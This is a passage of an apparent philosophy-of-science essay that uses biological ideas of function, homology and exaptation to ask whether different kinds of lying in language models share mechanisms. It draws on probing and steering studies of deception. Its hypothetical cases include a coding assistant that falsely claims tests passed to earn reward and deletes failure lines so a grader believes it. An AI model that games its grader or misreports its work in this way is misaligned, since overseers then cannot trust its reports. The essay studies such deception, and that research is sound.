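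The script would also have favoured always claiming success over reporting the opposite of the represented result, because reporting the opposite loses the reward whenever the tests pass. If the tests passed on some of the graded tasks, many of the claims that earned reward were true.

This affects whether case B is deception at all. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define a state as deceptive if it actually leads to misinformation and has the function of causing misinformation or of preventing someone from acquiring some information. The function can come from natural selection or from a person's intention. The definition is meant to distinguish deception from error. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the group, but this is an error, because alarm calls exist because they carried correct information often enough. An example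 of deception is the firefly genus *Photuris*, whose females eat males of another genus after luring them with imitated mating flashes, which exist because they misinform the males.

Most biological definitions also require the deceiver to benefit and the target to lose. Artiga and Paternotte reject this, partly because some lies leave the liar worse off and help the listener. Their definition is easier to apply to a language model because we don't have to decide whether reward benefits the model. But misinforming must still be the effect that explains the behaviour. If the script only looked for a phrase, case B fails this requirement.

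Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, made the requirement more specific. On their account, a deceptive state has the function of causing a false representation in a receiver by partly copying something else, as a stick insect copies a twig. A false claim that the tests passed fits the copying part well, because it copies what an honest assistant would say after a success. The part about the receiver is harder to apply when the receiver is a script. Artiga and Paternotte use "representation" broadly, for any state that is about the world and can be accurate or inaccurate, and they think insects have such states. A script might have one too. Suppose it sets a flag when it accepts a report. The flag is accurate if it means only that the report contains a certain phrase, but arguably inaccurate if the developers designed it to record that the work succeeded. On the second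 reading, the script has been misinformed in a thin sense.

Even then, causing an inaccurate flag may not be what the mechanism is for. Every *Photuris* imitation produces a false representation, because no *Photinus* female is there, but a disposition to claim success whatever the result often produces a true one. A component that acted only on failed tests would be more like the firefly, because every claim it produced would be false. So we cannot use this account to determine what was selected for until we know what the component does, and finding that out requires the kind of swaps and comparisons that causal-role analysis relies on.

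The case for deception could be much stronger with a human grader who reads the report and looks at the test log. Suppose one assistant claims success but leaves the failed test visible in the log, and the grader notices and gives it no reward. Another makes the same claim but deletes the line that records the failure, and the grader believes it and rewards it. The second assistant gets the reward because the grader has a false belief. If training on such rewards built a component that deletes the line, that component was selected for misleading someone, and misleading is its function in a quite ordinary sense. "Deception from reward pressure" covers both this history and the history with the script, so it does not pick out a single selected function.

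Whether a behaviour is deceptive also depends on when it occurs. Artiga and Paternotte consider a mutation that suddenly causes part of a population to misuse a signal. They call this something like a collective error, because the misuse has not spread because of its effects. By the same reasoning, the first false claim of success in training is not deceptive, even if the human grader believes it. Later claims are deceptive only once such claims have become more common because the grader believed and rewarded them. In the idealised example, the same sentence would be an error when its probability was 0.02 and a deception by the time its probability reached 0.98.

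### Functions passed on by an order

An instructed lie needs a different treatment. The assistant may never have seen an order to misreport this particular test, so training may never have rewarded that lie. Selected-effect theories seem to require every function to have a history of selection, which this lie would then lack.

Millikan's theory deals with such novelties through derived functions. A part has a direct proper function if its ancestors had the relevant effect and the part was reproduced because of that effect. It has a derived function if a device with a direct function produced it as a means of carrying out that function. In Millikan's best-known example, the device that arranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a surface of a colour that no chameleon has met before, the resulting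 pattern has no history of selection, but it still has the function of matching that colour because the device that made it does have such a history.

Instruction training plausibly produces a device of this sort, because it rewards a relation between the prompt and the output, namely that the output does what the prompt asks. When the model is told to misreport, the device produces an internal state that leads to the false report, and that state acquires the derived function of misleading the reader. The state has this function only while the instruction applies. A prompt asking for an honest summary would give the same device a different task.

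The argument for two mechanisms relied on a contrast between a mechanism for misleading and a mechanism for following instructions. Derived functions complicate that contrast, because the state behind an instructed lie can also have the function of misleading, as a means of obeying. If the grader in case B was a script, the mechanism there may be only for passing a check. The instructed lie is then the better candidate for deception by function. Artiga and Paternotte give a second reason for the same conclusion. Intentions can create functions, and the person who gave the order may have intended to mislead a reader. But much depends on the order's wording. An order to "say that everything passed" requires only a claim, and a mechanism that produces the claim has performed its function whether or not the claim is false.

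The two behaviours still have different selection histories, so the two-mechanism view holds in a revised form. In one case misleading is a means of obeying, and in the other it is a by-product of passing a check or, if the grader can be fooled, the way the network got its reward.

The two theories disagree more sharply about case B. Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson proposed the generalised theory partly because Millikan's seemed unable to give functions to behaviours learned through reward. Brandon Conley, whose criticism Garson discusses, replies that derived functions are enough. A synapse can have a function because the process that shaped it has the function of shaping synapses like that.

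The analogous process in case B is the training procedure, which the developers set up to produce an assistant that does good work and reports on it accurately. A component it produced would then derive its function from that purpose. Millikan notes that a producing device sometimes works under abnormal conditions, and its product may then be unable to perform its derived function. A grader that checks nothing looks like such a condition. So on a derived-function account, the component in case B may be a defective one whose function is to support accurate reports, while on Garson's account its function is to get reports accepted, and it works well. Both are selected-effect accounts, and both start from the same training run. Developers who want to call the false reports a malfunction have to say which account they are using, and their choice also affects how different cases A and B are. If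 both components have functions derived from what the developers wanted, an accidental false report is a malfunction in either case, which removes one of the original reasons for counting two mechanisms.

### A file assembled by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman has no evolutionary past, so on a selected-effect theory its heart has no function, although it pumps just as Davidson's did.

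A random process could in principle produce the same file of weights as a trained model. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance would be one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. Suppose it happens, and the file matches that of the assistant in case B. The randomly generated assistant makes the same false reports in response to the same prompts, and every patch has the same effect in both networks. But no grader ever rewarded it and nobody designed it, so its components have no selected functions. When it misreports a test, it is neither working nor malfunctioning, and by Artiga and Paternotte's definition it does not deceive anyone.

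Defenders of selected functions usually reply that such cases prove nothing against a definition meant for actual biology, where they don't occur. Millikan and Neander say this about earlier critics' examples of lions that come into existence in an instant, and Amundson and Lauder agree. The reply is a fair defence of the definition. A random file of this kind will never turn up either, and more realistic cases like it do have histories. Someone who copies the case B file reproduces the original, so the copy plausibly keeps the original's functions. Someone who works out the weights by hand to build a lying assistant gives its parts functions by intention, as a toolmaker does for a screwdriver.

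But the chance file is still a problem for anyone who counts mechanisms by selected function. As with weights typed in by hand, the explanation of how the false reports come about is the same without the training history. Most defenders of selected functions could accept this. Garson says that a trait's function depends entirely on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present dispositions. Millikan even objects to being treated as an opponent of Cummins. A defender can still say that the two files contain mechanisms of different kinds, as a counterfeit banknote differs from an identical one printed by the mint. But they would have to base this distinction on an interest in why the parts are there or in what counts as a malfunction.

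### Finding out what was selected

Amundson and Lauder give practical reasons why biologists rarely know what a part was selected for. One is that a part may have been selected for different effects at different times. Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl tested models of early insects in 1985 and found that very short wings did not help with flight but did help the animal warm up. Selection may have favoured small wings for warmth and larger ones for flight, and no one can say when the change came. A component of a language model could have a similar past if instruction training first preserved it because it helped the model obey, and later training on reward preserved it because it helped the model pass a check.

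The trait is also hard to identify. Suppose biologists track an insect population and find that the insects that can fly longest mate most often. Over the generations, average flight time increases. Wing area also increases, and so, probably, do muscle mass, the activity of several enzymes, and features with no obvious use in flight, such as leg length. Genes often affect many traits, so selection for one trait changes others. The biologists know that selection favoured longer flight, but not which trait was responsible for it.

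Amundson and Lauder mention laboratory experiments as an exception. Researchers impose the selection themselves, so they know what it favoured and can more easily separate the selected trait from traits that changed along with it. Reward training resembles these experiments much more than it resembles evolution in the wild. Developers can keep the grader's code, every scored output and a series of checkpoints. In case B, they could read the script and confirm that it never ran the tests.

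Detailed logs could even give each component a share of the improvement. Let J be the average reward, gᵢ the rate at which J changes with weight i, and Δwᵢ the change that one small update makes to that weight. The gain in reward from the update is approximately

ΔJ ≈ Σ gᵢ Δwᵢ

Adding up only the terms for the weights in one component gives that component's share. Biologists can usually recover far less about a wing. But the share combines the effects of everything the component does. Suppose a component makes reports both more confident and shorter, and the grader is another language model that scores both qualities highly. We could tell from the log that changes to the component raised the reward, but not whether confidence or brevity was responsible, so we could not tell what the component was selected for.

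To find out, developers would have to run the training again with a different grader. They could start from the same checkpoint and use a grader that ignores length, or one that runs the tests before giving reward. If the component developed the same way when only true claims of success earned reward, then training had not kept it because it got false claims accepted. Biologists can run this kind of experiment on fast-breeding laboratory animals, but not on the ancestors of zebras. Each test on a large model would require another training run and would separate only the effects that its grader treated differently.

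## Common descent: homology, analogy and reuse

Developers may have to retrain a model to find out what training selected a component for. The component's ancestry is easier to establish, because saved checkpoints contain earlier versions of it. Biologists also separate ancestry from selection, and they rely heavily on ancestry to decide which parts of two animals are the same.

The anatomist Richard Owen gave the classic definition of a homologue in 1843: "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function" (quoted in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*). A bird's wing and a lizard's forelimb are homologues. They look different and do different work, but both are modified versions of a common ancestor's forelimb. Rosenberg and Neander (2009) note in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?* that Owen took homologous parts to come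 from the same plan. He was not thinking of ancestors, but common descent has been a central part of the explanation since Darwin.

Analogous parts are alike in form or use but arose independently. For example, vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, evolved camera eyes separately.

Descent is a second way to count mechanisms by their history, and it can give a different answer from selected function. The malleus and incus, two small bones in the mammalian ear, are homologous to two jaw-hinge bones in some fish and reptiles, and to structures that support the gills in other fish. Selection favoured these parts for different effects at different stages, so a selected-effect account can treat them as three kinds of part, although by descent they are one part, altered twice. Similarly, an arrangement that training kept because it helped a network follow instructions could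 share descent with one that training kept because it helped the network pass a check.

Similarity alone does not establish homology. Some molecular biologists call two genes "50% homologous" when half of their aligned sequences match, but Griffiths regards this as a different word with the same spelling. The cosine between two directions in a network also measures only similarity. Luikham reports a cosine of 0.519 between the directions for fabrication with and without instruction. Both directions could have developed from one earlier direction, or training could have produced two similar directions separately.

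Anatomists care about the difference because homology lets them carry findings from one animal to another. In the 1830s Johannes Müller worked out the role of the Wolffian body, a structure in the embryo, in the development of the human urinary and genital organs. He studied salamanders, frogs and birds as well, using whichever animal gave the best view of each stage, because he was confident they all had the same organ. A developer who studies instructed lies to understand lies from reward pressure similarly hopes that findings about one will apply to the other.

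### Homologous as what?

Homologies form groups within groups. The wings of a sparrow and a flamingo are homologous as bird wings. A bird's wing and a lizard's forelimb are homologous as forelimbs of four-limbed vertebrates, and those forelimbs are homologous to the front fins of lobe-finned fish. A claim of homology is therefore incomplete until we specify what the two parts are homologous *as*. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings, because wings evolved separately in the two lineages.

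Whether two traits are homologous can also depend on the level of organisation. The vertebrate eye and the compound eye of insects share genetic mechanisms, which may have helped to form a simple light-sensitive layer before either kind of eye existed. These mechanisms are homologous, but the eyes are not homologous as eyes. Evolution can also preserve a larger structure while replacing what produces it. Some species of the rodent genus *Ellobius* have lost the Y chromosome and SRY, the gene that normally starts male development in mammals, but their male characteristics are still homologous to those of other mammals.

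Two models fine-tuned from one base model inherit much of the same low-level machinery, such as whatever parts keep track of grammar and earlier words. False reports in both models will depend on this machinery, much as both kinds of eye depend on old genes, but that doesn't make the arrangements that produce the falsehoods homologous. Conversely, an arrangement could be the same by descent even if one of its components were new. For example, further training might move the toy model's deceive signal D onto a new set of weights while leaving the rest in place.

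### Does function depend on descent?

Griffiths argues that anyone who assigns selected functions has already sorted parts by homology. The argument has three steps:

1. A part has a selected function only if it belongs to a lineage of parts with a history of selection for that function.
2. Organisms give birth to organisms, but hearts do not give birth to little hearts. Parts form lineages only as corresponding parts of ancestors and descendants, which is to say as homologues.
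3. To give a part a selected function is therefore to place it in a homologous type, and to add that selection favoured earlier members of the type for that effect.

Griffiths argues that homology does not in turn depend on function, because harmful mutations in two species can be homologous even though neither has a function.

Anyone who says that a component is for getting reports past a grader assumes that earlier versions of the network contained the same component. So the two-mechanism view can't replace descent with selected function for tracing parts through training, although it can still use selected function to divide them into kinds afterwards.

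Rosenberg and Neander accept all of this except the claim that homology never depends on selected function. They start from the usual definition of homology as sameness due to common descent. Common descent alone cannot make two organs the same, because all life has common ancestors and every organ would then be the same as every other. Biologists must first describe the parts they are comparing, and Rosenberg and Neander argue that this description often mentions selected functions.

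The ear bones are the main example. They differ from gill arches in position, number and material, and biologists connect the two through a chain of intermediate forms. In *Morganucodon*, a small early mammal, the same bones served both the jaw and the ear. An early jaw with several bones could also lose some of them and still work. These facts explain how selection could have moved bones from the jaw to the ear without leaving any animal unable to bite, which supports the claim that the bones are the same.

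Rosenberg and Neander also make the stronger claim that selected functions partly define some homologous types. A sparrow with a broken wing cannot fly, but its wing and a robin's still correspond as wings. In their view, the broken wing is a wing partly because of what selection favoured wings for. Griffiths can reply that the broken wing has the same ancestry as a healthy one, so descent already explains why it is the same part.

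Griffiths had also challenged the ear example when Neander used it earlier. In lizards the quadrate, the counterpart of the mammalian incus, supports the jaw and also carries vibrations from the ground. Griffiths argues that a change of function from biting to hearing therefore cannot mark where the quadrate ends and the incus begins, and he thinks anatomists drew the line by form. Rosenberg and Neander answer that a type can have more than one function. They add that being able to tell cups from saucers by shape does not show that their uses are irrelevant to what they are.

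The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Rosenberg and Neander call their position pluralist and allow that structure defines some homologous types, function defines others, and both together define many. Their argument about evidence is persuasive for ear bones, where biologists have to reconstruct a lineage from fossils and embryos. It is much weaker for a neural network with a good series of checkpoints, because a developer can follow a component's weights from one checkpoint to the next without any theory of what the component is for. Griffiths mentions that genomes are an exception to the second step of the argument, because gametes contain them and parents pass on copies. Copying a checkpoint likewise passes on a copy of every part of a network.

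Claims of homology between networks still depend on how the parts are described. If two models come from one base model, every component in either of them has an ancestor in the base. The claim that their deceptive parts share an ancestor is therefore trivial unless it specifies which part, such as the group of components that reverses a represented test result.

### Is the appeal to selection circular?

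Selected-effect theories would have a serious problem if biologists always had to describe parts by their functions. Nanay argued in 2010 that these theories are circular, and Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, sets out the argument. The argument is that an organ has the function of pumping blood because it is a heart and selection favoured hearts for pumping, but it is a heart because it has that function.

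Neander and Rosenberg replied in 2012 that we can explain the organ's function without mentioning hearts. On their view, the organ only has to come from a lineage of organs that selection favoured for pumping. Nanay objected that we cannot pick out the lineage without already knowing which of an ancestor's organs were hearts.

Capraru answers by dividing the lineage into short steps. To connect someone's kidney to the kidney of a primate that lived ten million years ago, we can connect it to the kidneys of the person's parents, then connect those to the grandparents' kidneys, and so on. Developmental mechanisms change so little in one generation that we can recognise them by their physics and chemistry. Sameness of lineage is transitive, so these short steps together connect the two kidneys, and we don't need a single function-free description that fits both. This works even if Rosenberg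 and Neander are right that functions define some of the broader types.

Training usually changes a network in even smaller steps. Each update changes the weights slightly, so the component before the update has an obvious counterpart after it. A developer could trace the reversing component back through thousands of updates without describing it as deceptive, and then ask which of its effects earned reward. So it isn't circular to say that training kept this component because it got reports accepted.

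However, following the weights doesn't always mean following the computation, because the job of reversing the result could pass from one group of weights to another during a long run. To follow the job, the developer would have to repeat the swap tests at successive checkpoints. The line of descent could also break. Capraru imagines an animal whose genes are all replaced in one generation, and concludes that any likeness between its traits and its parents' would be an accident. If developers reset a component to random weights and training then produced a similar one, the new component would not descend from the old one in any clear sense, though the rest of the network might have guided training towards the same solution.

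### Causal structure and ancestry together

DiFrisco (2025), in *Character individuation*, distinguishes functional, descriptive and developmental ways of identifying a "character", meaning a part, property or activity of an organism. These approaches can divide the same organism differently, and DiFrisco considers which of them suit which scientific purposes. In a network, the three approaches might correspond roughly to identifying a component by what it does, by measurable features such as its position and connections, or by how training formed it.

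DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023) point out in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation* that whether most traits are adaptations can depend on how one identifies traits. The same goes for a claim such as "reward training built most of this model's deceptive mechanisms". It might be true if we count every feature that detects a grader as a separate mechanism, and false if we instead count ways of turning a represented truth into a falsehood.

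Otsuka's *The Causal Homology Concept* (2022) defines homology as a correspondence of developmental mechanisms due to common ancestry, and formalizes this as an isomorphism of causal graphs over lineages. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Two graphs are isomorphic if we can pair off their points so that all the arrows match. Homology therefore requires both a common ancestor and graphs that still match.

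Otsuka's definition is about organisms, but we can try it on the toy deceiver, where K is the represented test result and D is the deceive signal. The causal graph has arrows from K and D to the report. It is the same whether D reverses K or forces a claim of success, because in both networks K determines the report when D = 0. Suppose two fine-tuned models inherit this structure from a base model, but D comes to reverse the result in one and force a claim of success in the other. The two arrangements would count as homologous but fail the swap test for having the same causal role, because the graph shows only which variables affect which, while the swap test also checks how they do so. A remedy tested on one model could therefore fail on the other, despite their shared ancestry.

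### Four ways the parts could be related

Suppose training kept one deceptive part because it carried out instructions, as in case A, and another because it got reports past a grader, as in case B. The two parts could be related in several ways.

The two mechanisms could be the same part, if a single checkpoint uses one reversing component for both kinds of false report. Homology hardly applies in that case, since we would be looking at one part on two occasions.

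The two mechanisms could be modified descendants of one component. Suppose developers train two models from a checkpoint that already contains a reversing component. Instruction training leaves the component much as it was, while training with the lenient grader turns it into one that always claims success. Like a bird's wing and a lizard's forelimb, the resulting components have a common origin but now work differently. This might also happen inside one network, if training gave two copies of a component different jobs. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) describes a precedent in genes. A duplicate of the gene for lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria, seems to have changed into the gene for α-lactalbumin, a milk protein that helps to make milk sugar.

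In parallel change, the common ancestor has the part but not the new feature. Suppose a base model represents test results and always reports them correctly. One team fine-tunes it to follow instructions, and another trains it with the lenient grader. Both procedures alter the same inherited component, which passes the result to the report, so that it can also reverse the result. The altered components are homologous as parts that pass on the result but not as parts that reverse it, just as bird and bat wings are not homologous as wings. The common starting point may still help explain why the changes were alike, because gradient descent makes small changes to the weights it starts from, and the same small changes may have been the easiest for both runs to make.

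Finally, two models could each develop a reversing component after separate pretraining from different random weights. Only this is convergence in the strict sense, because the two components have no common ancestor, even though the models may share an architecture and have learned from many of the same documents.

The three views then give these verdicts, if we take the mechanism to begin at D:

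| How the two parts are related | Present causal role | Selected function | Common descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part used on two occasions | One mechanism | One, perhaps with two functions | One |
| Two modified descendants of one part | Two if they now follow different rules | Two | One inherited part in two forms |
| Parallel change in fine-tunes of one base model | One if swaps have the same effects | Two | One inherited part, but the reversal arose twice |
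| Independent construction after separate pretraining | One if swaps have the same effects | Two | Two |

The conclusions about selected function depend on whether a model earned reward by obeying or by passing a check. If both models had earned reward by getting false reports past similar graders, the selected-function view could classify even independently built components as the same kind. Griffiths treats "wing" as this sort of category because it groups bird and bat wings by what selection favoured them for.

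Some histories fit none of the rows neatly. A new model trained on text that an older model wrote may pick up the older one's habit of lying, but that training passes on no weights, so the new model's components are new even though the older model helped to cause them. Developers can also merge weights from one model into another. A merged component would be a fairly close equivalent of what molecular biologists call a xenologue, a gene that entered a genome from elsewhere.

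### When reward takes over an old part

Suppose a model could already lie on instruction, and training with the lenient grader then reuses the same part. Gould and Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for cases like this in biology, where a feature is useful in its current role but natural selection did not build it for that role. The feature may have evolved for another role or for none.

One of Gould and Vrba's examples is the black heron, which flies with its wings but also spreads them over shallow water while fishing, casting a shadow that helps it see its prey. Close relatives that do not hunt this way have similar wings. Gould and Vrba therefore count the heron's wing as an exaptation for shading, but count the posture, and the changes in nerves and muscles that control it, as adaptations for fishing. Reward training could produce a similar division in a network by building a detector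 for graded reports and connecting it to an existing deceive signal. The detector would be the adaptation, and the older reversing component would be the exaptation.

In Gould and Vrba's terminology, adaptations have functions and exaptations have only effects, so the older component would not immediately have a new selected function. If reward then modified the component so that it worked better on graders, they would call those modifications secondary adaptations, which do have functions. On Garson's theory, even the unmodified component could gain a function once training had retained it over alternatives because it got reports accepted, provided that a network's components can be subject to selection.

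Instructed lying may depend on an exaptation. Pretraining favours whatever helps to predict text, and much of that text describes people who know one thing and say another. A component that represents what someone knows separately from what they say would help with prediction. Instruction training could reuse this component for obeying orders to lie, and training with a careless grader could later reuse it again. Gould and Vrba discuss a similar sequence for feathers, without insisting that it is correct. In this sequence, early feathers kept an animal warm, larger ones on the arms helped it catch insects, and only later were feathers used for flight.

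Some of the earlier stages may not have been useful. Darwin noticed that the unfused joints in a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have the same joints. He concluded that the joints came from the laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them. A network could likewise contain a component that arose as a by-product of training and did nothing helpful until a rewarded behaviour came to use it.

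A component's usefulness for fooling a grader is weak evidence that reward training produced it. Gould and Vrba give an example from biology of relying too heavily on such evidence. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. A leading expert on the species inferred that the female organs had evolved for this ceremony. But measurements in 1979 showed that female spotted hyenas had levels of male hormones as high as the males did, while females of two related species, which lack such organs, had much lower levels than their males. The organs could have started as a by-product of the hormones and only later been used in the ceremony. Gould and Vrba admit that the order could have been the reverse. With checkpoints, developers can at least check whether a component existed before reward training began.

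### One ability, different circuits

Separately pretrained models can acquire the same ability without acquiring the same parts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models that each use about a billion weights per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. One task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". All three models ranked the correct name above the wrong one at least 99.6% of the time.

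Xu looked for the relevant attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Previous-token heads attend to the word just before. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the recipient's name. S-Inhibition heads attend to the giver's name, and in earlier work on another model they made that name a less likely answer. Xu disabled each group by replacing its outputs with their averages, and measured the change in how often the model's top choice was correct.

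| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The S-Inhibition heads mattered most in OLMo, and the name-movers mattered most in OLMoE. As a control, Xu disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers in each of ten runs. This lowered OLMo's score by an average of 6.6 points, compared with 32 for disabling its S-Inhibition heads, and OLMoE's by only 0.5 points, compared with 18 for disabling its name-movers. The S-Inhibition heads still mattered in OLMoE, because although disabling them hardly changed its top choice, it reduced the model's average preference for the correct name over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 on its internal scoring scale.

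Xu repeated the comparison on three more tasks: choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lived in. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model depended mainly on the same group of heads to a similar extent. One model, OLMoE, showed some regularity, relying most on previous-token heads in every task except the one with names.

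Xu compares these results to vision, which vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods evolved separately, using different proteins. The comparison works for the ability as a whole, but homology at lower levels complicates it. Vertebrate and insect eyes share inherited genetic mechanisms, whereas separately pretrained networks inherit no weights from a common ancestor. Any likeness in the networks' smaller parts has to come from similar architecture, data or training.

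None of the tasks involved deception, but the results are still a reason not to assume that two deceptive models have the same causal roles because they tell the same lies. They don't prove that the three models follow different algorithms. Disabling a head shows that it matters but not what information it carries, which Xu did not investigate. By swapping activations, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits within one model that looked different behaved as one mechanism, and a similar test across these three models might also find common steps. Xu also tested only one pretrained copy of each model, so another copy of Pythia, trained from different random weights, might not depend on previous-token heads in the same way.

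## Do the causal roles match in real models?

So far we have assumed that the same parts do the same work in both of the coding assistant's false reports, but this may not be true of real models. Xu found that three models used different attention heads to complete the same sentences, and a single model might likewise tell two kinds of lie in different ways. Luikham tested a similar possibility by comparing instructed and incentive-prompted deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

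### Two kinds of lie in one model

Each of Luikham's prompts contained a scenario, a fact, and a question about that fact. In one instructed scenario, the model runs a fleet of delivery vehicles, and a person had to take over one delivery remotely. A user asks whether the vehicle completed the delivery by itself, and the prompt includes an instruction to answer deceptively. In one incentive scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a press injured a worker after its guard failed. Reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines, but nobody tells the model to hide it. Luikham studied both fabrication (asserting something false) and omission (leaving out something relevant and true) in each setting.

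The cosine of 0.519 mentioned earlier is between the two fabrication directions, computed from the model's responses at layer 35 of 80. For omission, the cosine was 0.435. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√d, so the chance level in this model's 8,192 dimensions is about 0.011. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is about 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. Both cosines rose when Luikham removed the component that separates the two settings, so some of the mismatch came from differences between the settings that were unrelated to deception.

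Luikham then trained probes on one setting and tested them on the other. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of deceptive responses and the share of honest responses that a probe labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on incentive-prompted cases scored 0.980 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed cases scored at best 0.893 on incentive-prompted ones, compared with 0.934 for probes trained on incentive-prompted cases. The probes that scored 0.893 correctly labelled about 97% of honest responses but missed about 18% of deceptive ones.

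The difference was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed cases identified only 16% of the incentive-prompted fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Probes trained on incentive-prompted cases identified all of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the omissions.

Luikham suggests two reasons for the asymmetry. Incentive-prompted deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects them would easily detect the more obvious traces of an order. A judge model also made some errors when labelling the incentive-prompted responses, and this noise may have kept the probes from relying on peculiarities of one setting.

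The design of the prompts suggests another reason. In the instructed setting, honest and deceptive responses follow different orders, so a probe can succeed by detecting which order the model received. The orders contain the word "fabrication" or "omission". In the incentive setting, both kinds of response follow prompts that describe a temptation, so a probe has to detect something else. This would explain why instructed probes did so badly at identifying the type of deception, since the incentive prompts contain neither word.

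### Shared information and shared causes

A probe can detect information that a network does not use, so a probe that works in both settings may be detecting something that does not help cause either kind of deception.

This possibility is serious here because Luikham's successful probes read activations from the response itself, when the model is already processing both a false answer and the fact it contradicts. A network might register that contradiction regardless of how the answer came about. Smith and colleagues describe such a feature, which would distinguish true from false statements whether or not the model had produced them. It would be useful for detecting lies, but a probe that relied on it could transfer perfectly between two unrelated mechanisms.

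The last token of the prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word) is a better place to look for a cause, because the model has not yet begun its answer. A probe trained and tested at that token on incentive-prompted cases scored only 0.530. Perhaps nothing in the network yet determines whether the answer will be deceptive, or perhaps something does but a linear probe can't detect it.

Other experiments show more directly that the information probes can read from a network may differ from what affects its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image-recognition networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching the corresponding parts changed the answer, even though probes could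 recover little about the count from them. The middle-layer result is as important for deception as the final-layer one, because a researcher who relied on probes alone could miss a shared cause.

Some of the features a probe uses may still affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided language models' activations into separate features and altered them one group at a time. Some features affected only the probe's reading, while a smaller group also affected the model's behaviour. A transfer score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feature, so researchers have to intervene to find out which kind two deceptive behaviours share.

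### Using one kind of lie to steer the other

Luikham did intervene, by adding deception directions to the model's activations or subtracting them at layers 19 to 32 while it wrote. Vectors computed at the last token of the prompt worked best. A judge model scored each response for deception from 0 to 100, with these average results:

| Prompt | Type | No steering | Subtract instructed vector | Subtract incentive vector | Add instructed vector | Add incentive vector |
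|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Order to deceive | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 | – | – |
| Order to deceive | Omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 | – | – |
| Order to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | – | – | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Order to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | – | – | 82.1 | 80.9 |

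Vectors from each setting changed behaviour in the other. The instructed vectors were generally stronger, but on incentive prompts the incentive vectors had a larger effect on omission, both when increasing it and when reducing it. Because the model rarely fabricated under an incentive, Luikham also analysed separately the scenarios where it had. Subtracting the instructed vector made 96.55% of these responses honest, and subtracting the incentive vector made 86.2% honest, compared with an average of 35% for random vectors. There were few such scenarios, but the difference from random vectors is large.

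These results are better evidence of a shared cause than the probes are, because they show that a state associated with instructed lies can produce or prevent lies where there is no instruction. But they don't show that the model enters this state when it deceives for an incentive without steering. Steering it strongly towards honesty might prevent both kinds of deception even if they have separate mechanisms.

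The vectors also affected more than honesty. Adding the instructed fabrication vector raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 4.81 to 9.12, while random vectors at the same strength raised it to 5.32 at most. Steering at this strength may put the network into states it never enters in normal use.

The directions that steered best were also not the ones most clearly shared by the two settings. At the last prompt token in layer 35, the cosine between the two settings' directions was 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, so they were almost unrelated. The steering vectors came from earlier layers, where the directions might have been more alike. Still, at layers 20 and 25, within the range that Luikham steered, the kind of instructed probe that later scored best on incentive-prompted cases did no better than chance.

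Galeone and colleagues describe a similar gap in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), which studies how models sometimes make up facts about things that don't exist. A direction in the models' activations separated real from invented names perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it barely affected whether the models refused to answer, and could make them invent more. The direction that did control refusal was poor at detecting invented names, and its cosine with the detecting direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. If deception works the same way, a cosine of 0.519 between two directions that detect lies is little evidence of whether the same parts of the model produce those lies.

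A steering vector could act like the earlier toy model's deceive signal D, which determines whether the network reports the represented result K truthfully. A fuller test would also swap K, by patching in activations from a run in which the fact was different. Suppose the swapped-in fact is that the vehicle completed its delivery alone, and the model still has an order or an incentive to deceive. A model that reverses whatever it represents should now deny this, while one that simply gives the answer that makes the company look good should tell the truth. Luikham did not run such swaps, so the model could follow different rules even in two settings where it responds to the same vector.

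A more basic limit of the experiment is that both settings used the same weights, so only the trigger differed. Even a complete match would have shown only that an order and an incentive can set off the same parts. Testing whether training with a careless grader builds or uses those parts requires a comparison with reward-trained models.

### Detectors that fail on new kinds of lie

If one mechanism produced most deception, we might expect a detector trained on one kind of lie to recognise others. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, which stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting as half:

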